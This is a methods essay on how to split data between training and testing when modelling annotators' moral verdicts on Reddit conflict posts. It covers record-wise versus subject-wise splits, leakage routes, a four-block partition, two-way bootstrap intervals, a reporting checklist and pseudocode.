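Medical researchers have debated whether it is always wrong to have the same person in both the training and test data. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, studied models that detect illness from phone and wearable sensors. Each person in such a study contributes many records. A *record-wise* split assigns individual records to the training or test data at random, while a *subject-wise* split keeps each person's records together.

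Their invented example has four people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a model tested on new people would be right about half the time. But if each person has ten records and the split is record-wise, the model can learn that 0.4 always belongs to a healthy person and score 100% by recognising people rather than the disease.

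Saeb and colleagues found the same effect in phone recordings of people doing six everyday activities. With data from two people, the error rate was 27% on a subject-wise split and 2% on a record-wise one. With all 30 people, the subject-wise error fell to about 7%, while the record-wise error hardly changed. Of the 62 clinical prediction papers they also reviewed, 28 had used record-wise splits. Among the papers that reported accuracy, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise splits and 13% for subject-wise ones. Those papers covered different illnesses, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

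*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents a disagreement between two of that paper's reviewers, with a reply from Saeb's team. Max Little argued that records can cluster by person and still be independent of one another. If each person's records scatter at random around a personal average, he reasoned, the pooled records are independent draws from one mixed population, and a random split gives two samples of that mixture. A subject-wise split puts different clusters on each side, so the model is tested on a different distribution from the one it learnt. It may then do badly because the training data lacks something it needs, rather than because it relied on identifying people.

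Little's argument holds if future records come from the same people as those in the study. A clinic that diagnoses new patients will see clusters of records that the study did not contain. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, said the right split depends on whether the model is meant for new patients or known ones. To estimate error for new patients, researchers must average over people, so all of a person's records belong on one side of the split. To forecast the health of a patient they already know, they need that patient's records on both sides. Saeb's team replied that with a record-wise split on a small group, a model could "diagnose" Parkinson's from the length of people's noses.

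They added that a random split is wrong even for forecasts, because the model trains on records from the patient's future. The forum data has the same problem, since a random split lets the model train on about seven other verdicts on a typical test post, including some written later. A model predicting the second reply to a new post would have only one earlier verdict. To estimate accuracy on the next reply, researchers should train on the earlier replies in each thread and test on the later ones.

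Little is still right that a new split doesn't repair a model that relies on identity, and that it may miss other shortcuts. If all the healthy people in a study are young, a model can learn to detect age, and a subject-wise split won't reveal this. He also warned that subject-wise scores are unreliable when there are few people. The fall in error from 27% to 7% in the phone data supports this warning, since a test on very few people can make a method look much worse than it would be with more training data.

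Little suggested running both record-wise and subject-wise splits and treating an unexpected gap as a sign of a shortcut. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs, calls this the current best practice and treats record-wise scores as too high and subject-wise scores as too low. But the two biases need not be equally large. In a simulation by Saeb and colleagues, the subject-wise error estimate was close to the true error on ten additional people, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. Little's warning about small samples matters for a moral judgement dataset with six annotators, but much less for one with 21,000 posts.

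### When overlap counts as leakage

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and sorted the errors into eight types. Some, such as duplicates across the training and test sets, are errors whatever the study claims. Repeated people or units are leakage "unless the scientific claim is about a distribution that has the same dependence structure". By this rule, the 86% accuracy on Reddit verdicts is a legitimate result for posts that already have verdicts, but it reflects leakage if researchers present it as accuracy on new conflicts.

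Kapoor and Narayanan put the burden of proof on researchers. In their 21-question "model info sheet", researchers argue that the training and test data are cleanly separated, that the model would legitimately have access to each of its inputs, and that the test data comes from the population the claim is about.

A doubly disjoint split can still fail the last of these. Kapoor and Narayanan describe an autism study that excluded borderline cases. These are often the hardest to diagnose, so the study probably overstated its accuracy. The filtered Reddit corpus likewise leaves out the two in-between verdicts and everyone with five verdicts or fewer. Scores on it apply only to clear verdicts by fairly regular commenters, however researchers split it.

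### One partition for all four conditions

There are two ways to test on new people and new situations at once. Viljanen, Airola and Pahikkala (2020), in *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models*, give a separate recipe for each condition, and the one for new pairs ignores every example with only one new member. Ilídio, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytrees*, divide the rows and columns once and use all four resulting blocks. Their design suits moral verdicts well:

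1. Write down the claim, including what the model will know about the annotator and the situation when it is used.
2. Merge reposts, updates and paraphrases of the same case, so that each case counts as one situation.
3. Draw 20% of the situations at random and, independently, 20% of the annotators. If the claim is about future posts, hold out the most recent situations instead.
4. Sort the verdicts into four blocks, according to whether the draw held out the situation, the annotator, both or neither.
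5. Set aside a random part of the block with neither held out, to test known annotators on known situations. Train on the rest.
6. Check each test verdict against the final training data. If all the verdicts on a "known" situation came from held-out annotators, the situation is in fact new, and its test verdicts belong in another block.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 within the training data to make the validation data.
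8. Choose the settings on the validation block that matches the claim, retrain on all the training data, and run the test once.

With 210,000 evenly spread verdicts, the size of the filtered Reddit corpus, the blocks are:

| | Training annotators (80%) | Held-out annotators (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Training situations (80%)** | 134,400, of which 126,000 for training and 8,400 for testing | 33,600 to test new annotators |
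| **Held-out situations (20%)** | 33,600 to test new situations | 8,400 to test both new |

The second partition takes validation blocks from the 126,000 training verdicts, with 20,160 for new situations, 20,160 for new annotators and 5,040 where both are new. Setting aside another 5,040 for the known-known condition leaves 75,600 verdicts for the first round of training. The final model trains on all 126,000, including the validation data.

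Holding out 20% of annotators and 20% of situations is a compromise. Holding out 10% of each would leave more verdicts for training but only 2,100 in which both are new, while 30% would give 18,900 of those but reduce the verdicts in which both are known to 102,900. The choice is harder with small datasets. The part of Social-Chem-101 in which 50 people labelled 400 rules has 20,000 verdicts, and holding out 20% of the people and 20% of the rules gives only 800 in which both are new. Those 800 come from only ten people, so the score would depend heavily on which ten were drawn.

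### The cost in data

Plepi and colleagues rejected a doubly disjoint split because discarding data "introduces a new confound". Henderson and colleagues repeat the objection in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*. They are right that a model trained on fewer verdicts may score lower for that reason alone, so comparing a random-split model trained on 147,000 verdicts with a doubly disjoint one trained on 126,000 would be misleading.

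The four-block partition avoids this problem for comparisons between conditions. It uses the same trained model for all four tests, so the amount of training data can't explain why accuracy is higher on one than on another. Viljanen and colleagues' recipe for new pairs would ignore the 67,200 verdicts in which only the situation or only the annotator is new, but here they become the tests for new situations and new annotators.

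The model still has less training data than it could have, which may lower all four scores. Researchers can estimate this effect by training on half, three quarters and all of the 126,000 verdicts. If the scores have levelled off, the missing data matters little. If they need a separate model for each condition, they should train each one on the same number of verdicts, preferably from the same number of situations.

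On the Reddit corpus, the known-known score should also be comparable with the published random-split results, because the training data would have similar numbers of verdicts per post and per annotator: about 7.5 and 12, compared with 7 and 11 in a random split that uses 70% for training. A known-known score far below 86% would suggest that something other than the split had changed.

A single random split can also give a high score by chance. Ilídio and colleagues divide the rows and the columns into *k* groups each, which gives *k*² ways to pair a held-out group of rows with a held-out group of columns. With five groups of annotators and five of situations, 25 partitions would test every verdict once, with both its annotator and its situation new to the model. Plepi and colleagues' models took about an hour each, so this would take about 25 hours per model, before any tuning. A faster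 design pairs the first group of situations with the first group of annotators, the second with the second, and so on. Its five partitions hold out every annotator and every situation exactly once.

Researchers should report the average and the range over these partitions. The partitions share much of their training data, so their scores aren't independent, and dividing their spread by the square root of 25 would make the average look too precise. Repeats are worthwhile because results vary between runs. In Geva and colleagues' smallest comparisons, which they ran nine times, the difference between the two kinds of split had a standard deviation of 5 to 11 points.

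Uneven workloads make block sizes vary more from draw to draw, but they don't change the average sizes, because any verdict still has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of landing in the both-new block. Suppose 100 popular posts held half of the 210,000 verdicts, or 1,050 each. The share of verdicts on held-out posts would typically be two percentage points above or below 20%, and the both-new block would vary by about 840 verdicts from its average of 8,400. Researchers can reduce this variation by sorting posts into bands by number of verdicts, drawing 20% from each band, and doing the same for annotators.

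Even with banding, about 20 of the popular posts would be in the test data and would supply half of the verdicts on new situations, so the accuracy would depend largely on those 20 conflicts. Calculating accuracy a second time, with every post weighted equally, shows whether those posts are driving the result. Researchers should also publish the number of verdicts, situations and annotators in each block.

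### Hidden routes around the split

A correct split of the verdicts isn't enough if test information reaches the model some other way. Annotator models are especially exposed, because they use so much material besides the verdicts:

| Route | How test information gets in | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator profiles | An average of everything a person wrote includes comments on test posts | Use comments on training posts, or from outside the corpus |
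| Graphs | A link exists because two people commented on the same test post | Build the links from training posts only |
| Embeddings and authorship networks | The network trains on text from the whole corpus | Train it on the training text only |
| Balancing and feature selection | Researchers copy rare examples or choose inputs before they split | Split first |
| Thresholds and stopping points | Researchers pick the value that gives the best test score | Pick it on the validation data |

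Henderson and colleagues avoided the profile problem by using a separate pool of comments from outside the 21,000 posts. But their "new" annotators, like those of Plepi and colleagues, had long comment histories, so they were new to the model but already active on the forum. To support a claim about first-time commenters, researchers would have to test the model with empty profiles.

Leakage through tuning is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the data. Saeb and colleagues warn that researchers very often choose settings that minimise the error over the whole dataset, including the test set. The right validation data also depends on the claim. Viljanen and colleagues report that the best settings vary with the kind of overlap between training and test pairs. Researchers who tune on situations that also appear in training may choose settings that favour memorisation, such as many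 passes over the same titles, and these could work poorly on new situations.

Researchers can also leak information from the test data into a model through their own development decisions. In their reply to Little, Saeb's team point out that developers who try one idea after another on the same test set are using its information, even if the model never trains on it. They recommend isolating the test data from the start or running a pre-registered replication.

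### New annotators with a few examples

Many uses fall between predicting for a known annotator and predicting for a completely new one. For example, a service might ask a new user to judge five sample cases before it predicts anything. The four blocks contain the data to test this. In the Reddit example, each of the 2,600 held-out annotators has about 13 verdicts on training situations and three on held-out ones. The model can be given examples from the 13 and tested on the other three.

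The test should compare zero, one, five and ten examples. Every step should use the same annotators and the same test verdicts, so the test can include only annotators with at least ten verdicts on training situations. Otherwise, the ten-example score would come from more active annotators than the one-example score, and they might be easier to predict. A control should give the model five verdicts from a different annotator. If accuracy rises as much as it does with the person's own verdicts, the model has learnt nothing specific to that person. As a further safeguard, Geva and colleagues' experiment with writers removed as many training examples as it added.

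A model that identifies annotators only by an ID number can't be evaluated with this test without further training, because it has learnt nothing about new IDs. Viljanen and colleagues point out the same limit in matrix factorisation, a method that learns a list of numbers for every row and column of a grid. The method can fill in missing cells, but it can't predict values for a new row or column.

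One remedy is to freeze the rest of the model and use the example verdicts to train only the numbers that represent the new person. If there are no examples, the model needs a shared "unknown annotator" ID, which it can learn if training replaces a random share of the real IDs with it. Henderson and colleagues also describe a 2024 method by Golazizian and colleagues that selects a few examples to capture how a new annotator differs from the general pattern.

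### What to report

A paper should report accuracy and macro F1 in all four conditions, even if its claim concerns only one. It should report each model score alongside three others computed on the same test verdicts.

The majority baseline shows whether the model beats a constant answer. The lookup predictor measures the accuracy that memorisation alone can reach. It scores the same as the majority baseline on new situations but may score much higher on known ones, where an annotator model that only matches it has shown no ability beyond memorisation. Comparing the annotator model with a text-only model trained on the same verdicts shows how much the annotator information adds. The Reddit studies lack this text-only score for their random and annotator-disjoint splits.

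Some papers make a stronger claim, that a model can predict how a particular person will react to a particular case. In the additive model, that reaction is the interaction between person and situation. A model could score well without capturing it, by learning only how strict each person is and how people usually judge each situation. *Scalable Pairwise Kernel Learning with Stochastic Vec Trick* (2026) uses the IC-index to test whether a model learns more than these main effects. A simpler check is to compare the model with a baseline that combines each person's leniency with each situation's NTA rate, though this is informative only when both are known.

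### Intervals that resample people and situations

The usual confidence interval is calculated as if every test verdict were independent. Suppose 33,600 test verdicts cover 4,200 new posts, eight for each, and a model that always answers NTA is right 70% of the time. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. But if differences between posts account for 44% of the variance in verdicts, as in the earlier lookup example, the true standard error is about 0.5 percentage points.

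A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the test data with replacement, so that some items occur several times and others not at all. A *two-way bootstrap* draws annotators and situations separately. In this invented example, a model has predicted eight verdicts and got five right, an accuracy of 62.5%:

| | Wedding | Spotify | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | right | wrong | right |
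| Finn | right | wrong | – |
| Gita | right | right | wrong |

Drawing three annotators with replacement might give Eva, Eva and Gita, and drawing three situations the same way might give Wedding, Spotify and Spotify. Each verdict's weight is the number of times its annotator was drawn multiplied by the number of times its situation was drawn. Eva's verdict on Spotify has a weight of 2 × 2 = 4, her verdict on the wedding 2, Gita's on Spotify 2 and Gita's on the wedding 1. All other verdicts have a weight of zero. The correct predictions have a combined weight of 5 out of 9, so the accuracy in this sample is 55.6%.

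Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range of accuracies, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. To compare two models, researchers should apply the same draws to both and record the difference each time. The same procedure works for macro F1.

The two-way bootstrap tends to make intervals too wide, because multiplying two random counts exaggerates the noise in single verdicts. The number of times a situation or annotator is drawn has a variance of about 1, but the product of two such counts has a variance of about 3. In the example with 4,200 posts, the method would give a standard error of about 0.6 instead of 0.5. In a block where few verdicts share a person or a situation, the standard error could be up to 1.7 times too large. A closer estimate uses three bootstraps, which resample only situations, only annotators and only single verdicts. It adds the variances from the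 first two and subtracts the variance from the third.

These intervals account for the choice of test data but not for the choice of training data or the randomness of training, so the range over repeated partitions is still necessary. Many papers report neither. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers that predict civil wars and found that nine gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One paper reported a score of 0.85, on a scale where guessing gives 0.50, from test data that contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that score.

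### Checklist and pseudocode

Before publishing a score, researchers should be able to confirm that:

- The claim states what the model will know about the annotator and the situation.
- Each case is on one side of the split, even if it has several IDs or wordings.
- Every test verdict is in the right block when checked against the final training data.
- Profiles, links, embeddings and thresholds use no test data.
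- The validation data has the same kind of overlap with the training data as the claimed use.
- All four scores come from equal amounts of training data.
- The majority baseline, lookup predictor and text-only model appear beside each score.
- Intervals resample both people and situations, and the paper gives the range over several partitions.
- The code and the lists of held-out IDs are public, so that others can check the split.

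The pseudocode below covers the partition, the tuning and the test. The `target` is the condition that the claim is about.

```
merge situations that describe the same case

partition(data):
    S = 20% of the situations in data, drawn within workload bands
    A = 20% of the annotators in data, drawn within workload bands
    core  = verdicts with situation not in S and annotator not in A
    known = random sample of core, as large as the block with both held out
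    train = core without known
    test  = all verdicts in data that are not in train
    for each verdict in test:
        block = (is its situation in train?, is its annotator in train?)
    return train, test

for each repeat:
    train, test = partition(all verdicts)
    fit, validation = partition(train)
    for each candidate setting:
        build profiles and links from fit, then train a model on fit
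        score the model on validation[target]
    rebuild profiles and links from train
    train the final model on train with the best setting
    for each of the four blocks in test:
        score the final model and the three reference models
        compute two-way bootstrap intervals
report the average and range over repeats
```
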